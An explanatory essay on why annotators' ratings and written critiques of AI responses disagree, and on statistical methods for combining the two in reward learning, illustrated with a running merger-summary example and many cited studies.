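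A test with planted errors showed this more clearly. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words and showed annotators both versions. The damaged version got the lower score 86% of the time, but annotators marked the damage only 56% of the time. So in at least 30% of cases, annotators scored the damaged version lower without marking the damage. Some of those lower scores may be chance, since people's scores vary from one reading to the next. The rest are the clearest cases of silence, because the researchers knew what was wrong with the text.

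Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) found in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that scores and error marks from the same experts can also rank systems differently. Thirteen professional linguists judged eight Russian translations of each English passage, marking errors and scoring accuracy and fluency separately. A human translation and the best machine system tied on the average of the two scores, at about 83.9 out of 100, but the human translation ranked third by error marks. They concluded that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators but less fluent. This may explain the different rankings, because the average score gives fluency half the weight and the sum of errors probably gives it less.

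In the original competition, annotators' marks on the same passages put the human translation first and that machine system fourth. Those annotators spent a median of 34 seconds on each translation and found 0.65 errors, while Popov and colleagues' linguists spent over six minutes and found 4.66. A developer who compares scores with hasty critiques may therefore find a disagreement that careful critiques would reverse.

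Even careful annotators mark many different errors when they repeat a task. When Kocmi and colleagues had annotators redo an MQM task two months later, their new marks overlapped with the old ones only about 30% of the time. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how well different annotators' error marks overlapped, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Pairs of humans reached 0.51, while four language models compared with humans reached 0.39 to 0.44. For minor errors, the figures were 0.33 for humans and at most 0.17 for the models. A critique is therefore partly a sample of what the annotator could have written, and if she wrote it again, she would include some of what she left out.

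### Direct measurements of scores against text

There is almost no direct evidence of how often ratings and critiques disagree in AI feedback. Tamber and colleagues came close with PrivacyAlign but gave no conflict rate. Bansal and colleagues collected written explanations but published them only as examples. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 7.6% of the justifications were uninformative because they favoured neither response, but this figure doesn't measure how often the others contradicted the label. No published study of AI feedback seems to have reported a conflict rate after hiding the scores from the reader and correcting for the reader's mistakes.

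Other fields offer larger datasets. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (Wen, 2026) used reviews of more than 30,000 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, to predict which papers were accepted. Models given only the scores were right up to 91% of the time, compared with up to 81% for models given only the text. Wen attributes the gap to politeness, because even reviews of rejected papers contained more positive words than negative ones. This is indirect evidence about conflict, since the people who decide on a paper can see its scores, which gives scores an advantage even if every review matches its score. But if AI annotators are similarly polite, the scores implied by their critiques will tend to be too high. A developer should check for such a general shift before treating each gap between rating and critique as a separate conflict.

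Product and travel reviews allow a direct comparison because they include both a rating and a text. *Fault of Our Stars* (Abaiyan, Sutharsan et al., 2026) compared the two in 16,156 reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka. A language classifier labelled each review positive, neutral or negative from the text alone. The study counted four or five stars as positive, three as neutral and one or two as negative, and found a mismatch in 18.6% of reviews. Positive texts with three stars made up 38.4% of the mismatches, and neutral texts with four or five stars another 28.3%. Only 11% of the mismatches, or about 2% of all reviews, paired a positive text with a negative rating or the reverse.

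Earlier work suggests that many mismatched reviews are mixed. *A study on text-score disagreement in online reviews* (2017) trained a classifier on hotel reviews from Booking and ran it on about 160,000 from Tripadvisor. The reviews it flagged tended to combine praise and complaints. A guest who loved the location but hated the breakfast can reasonably give four stars, and a classifier that weighs the two differently will flag the review.

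The 18.6% also needs correcting for the classifier's mistakes. It classified only 83% of 300 hand-labelled reviews correctly. Even if every reviewer's text had matched their stars, a classifier that misread 17% of texts would have flagged about 17% of reviews. With 83% as the specificity, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true conflict rate of only about 2%. That estimate is fragile too, because the classifier's errors may not be spread evenly and the 300 reviews may not be typical. Abaiyan and colleagues had hand labels for 1,000 reviews, and anyone with the data can avoid the classifier by comparing those labels directly with the stars.

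## Finding out why they disagree

The annotator gave the merger summary a 4, and readers who saw only her critique gave it a 2. A developer who wants fewer such conflicts has to know what causes them, since a finer rating scale won't help if annotators are leaving reasons out of their critiques. One record rarely reveals the cause, because a misplaced click, an unwritten reason and a habit of writing harshly can all produce the same 4 and the same critique.

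The annotator herself can supply the missing evidence. A few weeks later, when she has probably forgotten her answers, the developer asks her to rate the summary again and write a new critique. She then reads her old critique, mixed in with other people's and without the summary or the rating, and infers a score from it as the other readers did. The likely causes predict different results:

| Cause | New rating | New critique | Score she infers from her old critique |
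|---|---|---|---|
| Slip when rating | 2 | Same faults | 2 |
| Different weights for scoring and explaining | 4 | Same faults | 2 |
| Incomplete critique | 4 | May add the missing reason | 2 |
| Personal wording | 4 | Same faults, equally blunt | 4 |
| No real opinion | Unpredictable | May change too | 2 |
| Reason invented afterwards | 4 | Often different reasons | 2 |

These are tendencies, and one record is weak evidence because people's ratings vary from day to day. Gaps will also shrink a little on the second attempt whatever their cause, because the developer chose the records with the largest gaps and some of those were large by chance. Repeating some records without conflicts helps show how much ratings normally change. Some causes still need separate tests.

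### Slips and coarse scales

An annotator may know what she thinks but record something else by mistake. She may click the wrong button, read the scale upside down or paste her critique into the form for another summary. If this happened in the merger record, she meant to give a 2. If she has the scale upside down, her ratings will run opposite to everyone else's across many items, and a misplaced critique will mention things that aren't in the summary. An ordinary misclick can't be detected from a single record, but if misclicks are the cause, critiques across a whole dataset should be more favourable than the ratings about as often as they are less favourable. The ends of the scale are an exception, because a misclick can only lower a 5.

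A coarse scale causes conflicts even when nobody makes a mistake. An annotator whose opinion is 3.5 might round up to 4, while a reader who takes her critique to mean 3.4 rounds down to 3. Rounding moves each number by at most half a point, so it can turn one opinion into two neighbouring ratings but can't push them further apart. In the merger record, the 4 stands for an opinion of at least 3.5 and the 2 for one of at most 2.5, so at least one point of the gap must come from something other than rounding.

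For one-step conflicts, a developer can give a random half of the annotators a scale from 0 to 100 and see whether the gaps shrink to a few points. With preference labels, the developer can instead let a random half choose a tie. If the scale was the problem, that half should produce fewer labels that their critiques don't support.

### Different weights for scoring and explaining

People can also weigh the same qualities differently depending on how they have to answer. The classic evidence comes from gambling and compares choices with prices, not ratings with critiques. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing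 \$2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, at \$3.95 and \$3.94.

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students rated their preference for the safe bet just as strong when they later reversed it as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

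Lichtenstein and Slovic then asked whether careless answers alone could produce this pattern. Let $p$ be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and assume that random errors sometimes flip a choice or the order of two prices. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which both answers favour the safe bet and $d$ the share in which both favour the risky one. Let $b$ be the share in which students chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher, and $c$ the share with the opposite reversal. Random errors would then imply

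$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The observed shares were $a = 0.085$, $b = 0.425$, $c = 0.031$ and $d = 0.459$, which make the right-hand side about 0.29. Because $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25, no value of $p$ fits, so random errors cannot be the whole explanation. The imbalance is clear even without the formula, since 42.5% of cases reversed in one direction and 3.1% in the other.

A developer can build the same table from pairs in which one response is better written and the other more accurate. If many labels favour the better-written response while their critiques favour the more accurate one, and few do the opposite, slips are unlikely to be the main cause. But the imbalance doesn't prove that the weights differ, because it would also appear if annotators rarely mentioned good prose in their critiques.

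Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that the weights change because people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, offered a more general principle, called compatibility, which is that a feature counts for more when it comes in the same form as the answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so prizes weigh more in pricing than in choosing. In one study that Tversky describes, 71% of people chose an 8/9 chance of \$4 over a 1/9 chance of \$40, but 67% put the higher price on the \$40 bet. When the prizes were things like cinema passes or restaurant dinners, reversals fell by almost half.

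The effect also appears outside gambling. In another of Tversky's experiments, people predicted companies' market value from the previous year's value in dollars and the company's rank by profits. Those asked to answer in dollars gave the dollar figure twice as much relative weight as those asked to answer with a rank.

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic developed this dependence on the task into a general theory. Their best-known finding is that the most important quality counts for more when people choose between two options than when they adjust one option until the two seem equally good. That difference can reverse an annotator's preference even if their view of each quality stays the same. Say they think the first merger summary deserves 5 for clarity and 2 for accuracy, while a clumsier one deserves 3 and 4. With 60% of the weight on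 accuracy, the clumsier summary wins by 3.6 to 3.2. With 40%, the first wins by 3.8 to 3.4.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that the most important quality influenced choices most, rating-scale judgments less, and matching, the task of making two options equal, least. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the difference between tasks to people's goals, because telling options apart draws attention to the most important quality and making them equal does not.

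None of these experiments involved written critiques, so applying them to annotation is partly guesswork. Plausibly, annotators who write critiques focus on faults they can name and locate. An annotator can easily write "It gives the wrong year", but would struggle to say much about why a good summary is easy to read. Suppose clarity and organisation carried two-thirds of the weight in the annotator's rating of 4 but only a tenth when she wrote her critique. With the weights from her critique, the same scores for the four qualities would average 2.3.

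Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) disputed the theory. They reported results that changing weights did not explain and proposed that people combine the information by a different rule in each task. For instance, an annotator might average a summary's qualities when she rates it but treat one factual error as disqualifying when she writes about it. Under both accounts, the conflict would recur if she repeated the task, but under the second, no change in the weights would reconcile her two answers.

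To test whether annotators weigh aspects differently when they rate and when they write, a developer can collect aspect ratings for a few hundred responses and fit two regressions. One predicts the overall ratings from the aspects, and the other predicts the scores that annotators infer from their own old critiques. If clarity gets a weight of 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second, annotators are giving it less weight when they write. The comparison should include only critiques that mention every aspect, because critiques that omit clarity would also lower its weight.

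Confronting the annotator with the conflict is less reliable. In a later experiment with real winnings, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how someone could use their answers to take points from them repeatedly, and two refused to change anything. One student in that experiment had chosen the safe bet three times but also priced the risky one higher three times, at 500, 650 and 550 points against 400 for the safe one. When they asked, he said he was satisfied with his answers. Annotators who revise a rating under such questioning may be correcting an error or just giving in.

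### Missing reasons and personal wording

If the annotator never wrote down what she liked most, such as the simple explanation of the deal, a developer can ask, "Did anything else affect your rating?" But being asked may lead her to make something up. To check for this, the developer can also ask the question about records without conflicts. If annotators add an important merit to 60% of the conflicts and 55% of the other records, the question itself is probably prompting most of the additions.

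Editing the response avoids that difficulty. The developer removes only the simple explanation and has new annotators each judge one version. If the shorter version gets lower ratings but critiques of the original seldom mention the explanation, people value the explanation without writing about it. Kocmi and colleagues found unmentioned faults in translations in much the same way, by planting errors.

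Sometimes the critique is complete, but readers misjudge how serious a particular annotator means her words to be. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* provides some evidence that personal habits are strong enough to matter. It trained classifiers to recognise which of four annotators had labelled whether one sentence follows from another and explained the label. A classifier was right 57% of the time with a single annotation, against 25% by chance, and 96% of the time when it averaged 50 annotations from the same person. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used "might", "could" and the first person most.

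Annotators also differed in how they used numbers. In a second dataset, four people scored how close two questions were in meaning, from −5 to 5. One gave low scores 59.2% of the time, while another gave high scores 79.2% of the time to the same pairs. None of this shows that annotators use the same words to express different degrees of severity. A classifier can recognise someone by her long sentences even if she uses "wrong" to mean the same thing as everyone else.

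A developer can begin by calculating the average gap between the ratings each annotator gives and the ratings readers infer from their critiques. If this annotator's ratings are usually 1.5 points higher than readers infer, the two-point gap on the merger summary is only half a point more than usual for her. The average doesn't show whether she writes harshly or rates generously. To find out, the developer can give all the annotators the same ten critiques by strangers and ask what rating each one implies. If she takes "it gives the wrong year" to mean a 4 when most people take it to mean a 2, those words are milder to her than to most people. If she also takes it to mean a 2, she is more likely to be a generous rater.

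### No real opinion

An annotator may also rate a response only because the form requires a number. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked at different times, were only weakly correlated.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to AI feedback and divide annotators' answers into four categories. A non-attitude is an answer from an annotator who has no preference, so it carries no information about what she values. A constructed preference is one she forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change when something else does. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the procedure, such as when an annotator misunderstands the task. A genuine preference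 is a real opinion, though it may not be fully settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these categories in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbots' replies. They compared ratings with later ratings by the same person and did not use critiques. In 44 cases, someone had rated the same reply, to the same prompt and from the same model, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified the cases by hand:

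| Category | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

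The 57% covers only cases chosen for their inconsistency, so it does not mean that most ratings in PRISM reflect no opinion. In the wider set of 683 near-identical pairs, each rated by a single person, 136 pairs (20%) had scores that differed by 15 points or more.

The classification also depends heavily on what Ghafouri and colleagues could imagine. They called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about the content, and they put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference. The greeting could also have received different ratings because it appeared beside better or worse replies each time, since the cases were matched on the prompt, the reply and the model, but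 not on the surrounding replies.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Some of the prompts make the same request in different words. When one person rated two such prompts, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

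These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of annotators changes the answer, but not that the consistent annotators were right about harm.

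One objection is that annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the content and wording of the prompts. This reply is reasonable for the reactor prompts but weaker for the greeting, where a careless movement of the slider would look the same. Another objection is that statistical models of noise can already handle unreliable annotators. The researchers reply that the categories call for different remedies. A developer might discard a non-attitude, ask about a constructed preference more carefully and repair the form that produced an artifact, whereas a single noise model would treat all three as versions of the same problem.

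They answer the complaint that repeated ratings cost too much by arguing that even a small set of repeated items is informative, though nobody yet knows how small it can be. They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across datasets, or whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

The annotator in the merger record probably had some opinion, because she must have read the article to notice the wrong year. But she could have clear views about each fault and no view about what overall rating, from 1 to 5, they justify. Her critiques would then mention the same faults each time while her ratings varied. This is a good reason to repeat both the critique and the rating, since repeating only the rating would make it look as if she had no opinion at all.

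### Reasons invented afterwards

A critique can describe a response accurately without explaining the score. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. In their best-known demonstration, people judged four identical pairs of stockings in a row and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. Instead, they described differences they thought they had noticed.

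An annotator could likewise give the merger summary a 4 because she liked its short paragraphs, without realising that this was the reason. When she has to explain her rating on the form, she looks through the summary for things to write about and finds the wrong year and the missing job losses. Both faults are real, but neither had much influence on her rating.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would justify choices they had not made. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps while the experiment was running. Wu recruited 50 people online and had each of them judge 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the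 better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected.

In 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%, the annotator wrote a justification without objecting. Language models then compared all 200 texts with both responses to see which one each text was describing, and Wu reports a manual check of their classifications:

| What the annotator wrote | Cases | Share |
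|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| A justification that fits the response they originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| A justification that fits the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

One annotator had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet. The annotator praised this other response for its "specific and accurate information" and cited a detail that appeared only in it.

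The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled, because nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The page showed only one response, with no label such as A or B, so people had to rely on memory. Many annotation forms instead keep both responses on the screen. The pairs may also have been hard to judge, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

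Wu's experiment shows that a fluent justification does not prove that its reasons led to the choice. Annotators who did not notice the swap wrote justifications that were as long as ordinary ones and took as long to write, so a developer could not have identified them by length or writing time. The experiment does not show how often ordinary critiques contain invented reasons, because Wu created every mismatch. An annotator who explains a choice she made herself can remember some of her reasons and has no false choice to defend. Wu also traced only the justifications that followed a swap, so it is unclear how many of the 71 vague ones were due to the swap and how many came from people who always write "Good response. I like it."

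To find out whether stated reasons affect ratings in ordinary data, a developer can change the features that critiques mention. New annotators rate either the original merger summary or a version that corrects the year and adds the job losses, preferably on a fine scale so that the ratings have room to rise. If such corrections barely change the ratings across many responses, those faults had little effect on the scores. The developer can also vary something nobody mentions, such as the order of two responses or the length of the paragraphs, and see whether the scores change while the reasons stay the same.

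Wu's swaps closely resemble an ordinary error in which a form records the wrong choice. In 87 of the 200 cases, the annotator either objected or wrote a justification that fitted the original choice, so the text could have revealed the error. In 42 cases, the justification supported the wrong response and would have made the error harder to find.

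## Deciding which to believe in a single case

The developer still has to store a rating for the merger summary, and the annotator may no longer be available to explain hers. There are good arguments both for the 4 she gave and for the 2 that her critique implies.

### The case for the score

The argument for keeping the 4 has three premises. A reward model has to learn how good a response is overall. Only the score expresses this, because the annotator weighed the response's merits against its faults to choose it. And her critique is a poor guide to how she weighed them, because people often don't know what caused their own judgments.

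The first premise holds as long as the policy needs a single reward for each answer. The second is open to challenge, because annotators may weigh an answer's strengths and flaws badly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers rate 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5. Other workers marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. An annotator who gives a 4 to a summary with the wrong year may be showing the same leniency toward factual errors.

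Some of that leniency may come from the method. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a measure similar to kappa), and an error that people mark inconsistently will seem to matter less than it does. The reply is also weaker for the merger summary, because its annotator noted the wrong year and still gave the summary a 4.

The swapped choices in Wu's experiment are good evidence for the third premise. But the year is wrong whether or not it influenced the rating.

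### The case for the critique

One reason to believe the 2 implied by the critique is that other people can check a critique, whereas nobody can check a bare 4. A critique also shows what the annotator noticed, which helps distinguish a careful judgment from a careless one. If her claims are true and would lead a reader to give a 2, the developer should believe the 2.

Large mistakes can go unnoticed when people look only at the numbers. Wu cites a bug in the scoring of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-written ratings and critiques. Nobody found the bug until someone inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

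One reply is that checking is harder than it sounds. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Working alone, the specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of the 143 claims with known answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three AI fact-checkers, each stronger than the last.

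Of the 143 claims in the test, 120 contained planted errors, so anyone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The results therefore mainly show that specialists miss errors when they work alone and catch more when someone points to evidence. The specialists didn't simply defer to the AI. In one round, those who had been wrong accepted a correct AI verdict 80% of the time, while those who had been right accepted a wrong one 17% of the time. An adjudicator should therefore start from the annotator's specific claim ("it gives the wrong year") and look for evidence for or against it, which is easier than searching the whole summary for faults.

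Another reply is that annotators are also biased in what they notice. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request. Workers marked more factual errors in these texts, though they were irrelevant rather than less accurate, probably because a bad first impression affected the workers' other judgements. The researchers also had models write in a cautious or an assertive tone and checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Workers missed more of the factual errors when the tone was assertive.

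Even a perfect check of the critique's claims doesn't settle whether to believe the critique or the score. Suppose an adjudicator confirms that the year is wrong and the job losses are missing. The annotator knew about both problems when she chose a 4. The readers who arrived at a 2 had to decide how much those problems mattered, and they had seen less than she had. The score is better evidence than the critique of how much the problems mattered to her, although the critique is better evidence of what is in the response.

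### Averaging the two

A developer who can't choose between the numbers can treat both as noisy measurements of one quality. Let $q$ be the score that a careful adjudication would settle on. The rating is $y = q + e_y$ and the implied score is $c = q + e_c$. The errors average zero, have standard deviations $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_c$, and have a correlation of $\rho$. If the rating gets weight $w$, the estimate is

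$$\hat{q} = w y + (1-w) c$$

and the variance of its error is

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_y^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_c^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_c$$

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sigma_c^2 - \rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_c}{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_c^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_c}$$

Suppose the rating has an error of 0.8 and the implied score an error of 1.2, which is larger because a reader had to interpret the text. With independent errors, $w = 1.44/2.08 = 0.69$, and the estimate is $0.69 \times 4 + 0.31 \times 2 \approx 3.4$. The errors may well be correlated, though, since both numbers start from one person's reading. A confident tone, for instance, could raise her rating and also hide faults that she would otherwise have written about. A correlation of 0.5 moves the estimate to 3.7:

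| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the rating | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Estimated quality | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Error of the estimate | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| Gap of 2, in standard deviations | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large | 17% | 6% |

The chances in the last row assume that the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors are also independent, about one record in six would have a gap of 2 or more even if nobody had clicked the wrong button or misread anything. A gap of 2 is therefore a reason to recheck the record, but it doesn't necessarily mean that someone made a mistake.

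Correlated errors also make the critique less useful. At a correlation of 0.5, combining the two numbers reduces the error only from 0.80 to 0.79. At 0.67 the critique gets no weight, and at 0.8 the estimate rises to about 4.5, higher than either number. It rises because, if the two numbers share most of their error and that error is larger in the critique, a very low implied score suggests that the rating is too low as well.

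A developer can estimate the error figures by adjudicating a few hundred records and comparing both numbers with the results. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They had people give feedback on tasks with a known goal and measured their reliability separately for demonstrations, comparisons and commands to stop. Using the measured reliability worked better than assuming a standard value, and assuming too much reliability did more harm than assuming too little. Doubling both errors leaves the estimate at 3.4 but halves the gap in standard deviations, so a developer who is unsure should use the larger figures.

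### Where the average misleads

Averaging treats every step on the scale as equal, but ratings only give an order. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use a standard alternative called the ordered logit model. Each rating covers a range of an underlying reward $R$, and the boundaries $\psi_k$ between ratings need not be evenly spaced:

$$P(y = k) = F(\psi_k - R) - F(\psi_{k-1} - R)$$

Here $F$ is the same S-shaped function that Bradley-Terry uses. Suppose one annotator's boundaries are at −3, −1, 0 and 2. Her 4 covers rewards from 0 to 2, a range twice as wide as her 3. A response with a reward of 1 would get a 4 from her 46% of the time, a 5 27% of the time and a 3 15% of the time. A 3 is halfway between a 2 and a 4 on the form, but her 3 need not be halfway between them in quality.

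The average also assumes that the errors cancel out. If annotators find faults easier to write about than merits, their critiques will be too harsh in every record, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias. The developer has to measure the bias and correct for it before averaging. If implied scores are 0.8 too low on average, the merger critique counts as 2.8, the estimate with independent errors rises to 3.6, and the gap shrinks to 0.8 standard deviations.

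The most serious problem is that the two numbers may measure different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each may answer consistently. Similarly, the annotator may rate the merger summary on how well it reads but criticise its accuracy. If so, there is no single $q$ to estimate, and 3.4 describes neither judgment.

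### Reading both as choices

The averaging model needs the critique as a number before it can start. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a more general approach that treats every kind of feedback as a choice. A person could have done several things, and what she did is evidence of what she wanted. Their work concerns robots, and it requires a developer to specify three things for each kind of feedback:

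- The choice set $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the person could have done.
- The grounding $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function $r$ applies to behaviour and not to sentences or button presses.
- The rationality $\beta$ describes how reliably she picks the best option, from 0 for random choices up to infinity for perfect ones.

The probability that she picks option $c$ is then

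$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

If an option could mean several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. For a choice between two responses with $\beta = 1$, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. It also covers less obvious feedback, such as switching a robot off. The person could have let the robot carry on, so she must have thought that stopping was better. Praise and punishment depend on expectations, so Jeon and colleagues interpret punishment as a sign that the person prefers what she had expected the robot to do. By analogy, a rating of 4 might mean "better than I expected from a chatbot", while the critique compares the summary with the article.

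Language is the hardest feedback to interpret, because the reader also has to consider what the person could have said instead. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but anyone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Similarly, the annotator who wrote the merger critique could have written "Unusable, because it gives the wrong year." Instead, she began with praise and put the faults after a "but", so a reader might infer a rating of 3 instead of 2. This inference is weaker if the form allows only one sentence, because she may have left things out for lack of space.

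To combine several pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities. Suppose the merger summary's true quality is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4 before anyone judges it, and the developer has estimated how often each quality leads to a 4 and to a critique like this one:

| True quality | Chance of a rating of 4 | Chance of this critique | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
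| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 30% |

The most probable quality is 3, although it would be 4 given the rating alone and 2 given the critique alone. The weighted average for independent errors is a special case of this calculation, in which both sets of chances follow bell curves.

Multiplying the likelihoods of two pieces of feedback is valid only if the two are independent given the true quality. Jeon and colleagues note that this fails when people can choose which kind of feedback to give, because the choice is itself informative. In their simulations, a robot approached lava and a simulated person could either correct its path or switch it off. Learning was more accurate when the model accounted for which option the person chose. But when the person chose at random, treating the choice as deliberate made learning less accurate.

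Annotators who give both a rating and a critique face a similar choice about what to put in each. An annotator who knows that the developer will see her rating of 4 may feel no need to praise the summary in her critique. Someone who reads only the critique will then infer too low a score. Hiding the score from readers is necessary for counting conflicts between ratings and critiques, but it can also create conflicts when annotators leave praise out of the critique.

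### Keeping the uncertainty wide

Multiplication also goes wrong when the developer has misjudged one of the sources. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof's *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Trusting her words leads to a confident inference that she prefers toast, while trusting her actions leads to a confident inference that she prefers cake, so at least one of the inferences is wrong.

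In a case like the merger record, multiplying can make the developer very confident of a quality far from both numbers. If the developer believes that the two numbers have independent errors of only 0.3 each, the combined estimate is 3 with an error of 0.21, even though 3 is more than three standard deviations from either number.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the developer should retreat to a wide range of possible rewards until more information arrives. They assume that each source has already produced a complete reward function, which assigns a weight to every feature of the world, such as the number of cakes. They want the combined range to meet four requirements:

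- It should include rewards that take some weights from one source and some from the other, because each source may be right about different features.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. If Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, she may really want something in between.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, rewards in the range should lead to it too.
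- Neither source's behaviour should dominate.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines the behaviour that the two reward functions produce instead of their weights. It picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates an agent that pursues the first reward function in 30% of runs and the second in the other 70%. It then finds the single reward function that best explains all the runs. Repeating this with other proportions produces a range of reward functions.

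Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that each of these leads to behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of the two original behaviours. Pursuing any of them is therefore at least as good, by the true reward, as pursuing the worse original. This guarantee is modest, because both originals may be bad.

MIRD meets the last two requirements but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, also mixes the weights feature by feature. It meets the first two requirements and the last, but only a weak version of the third. The two methods led to different behaviour in a small simulated kitchen, where a cautious planner tried to keep open options it might need later. One source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. Cake and toast require dough, while pasta requires the flour itself. With MIRD, the planner made dough, which is sensible if one source is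 right overall. With MIRD-IF, it kept the flour in case pasta turned out to be best, which is sensible if each source may be partly wrong.

The kitchen also exposed a flaw in the bell-curve average, which is that its error depends only on settings fixed in advance and not on how far apart the sources are. Both sources gave cake a positive weight, one of 1 and the other of about 0.1. The average was 0.55 with an error of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the planner didn't bake one. The merger estimate has the same flaw, since its error is 0.67 whether the critique implies a 2 or a 4.

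MIRD needs two complete reward functions and an environment to simulate, so a developer can't run it on a single summary but can still apply its idea with a simple mixture. Suppose there is a 69% chance that the rating is the number to believe and a 31% chance that it is the implied score. The expected quality is still 3.4, but its error is now 1.3. If both numbers had been 4, the error would have been 0.9. The developer can use the larger error to identify the records that most need another look.

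### Newer work on several kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* and *MAVRL* have since combined more kinds of feedback, though only in simulations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a reason to expect this to help. It proves that two sources together leave less doubt about the reward than either alone if each resolves questions the other leaves open. Ratings and critiques plausibly meet this condition, because each carries information the other lacks.

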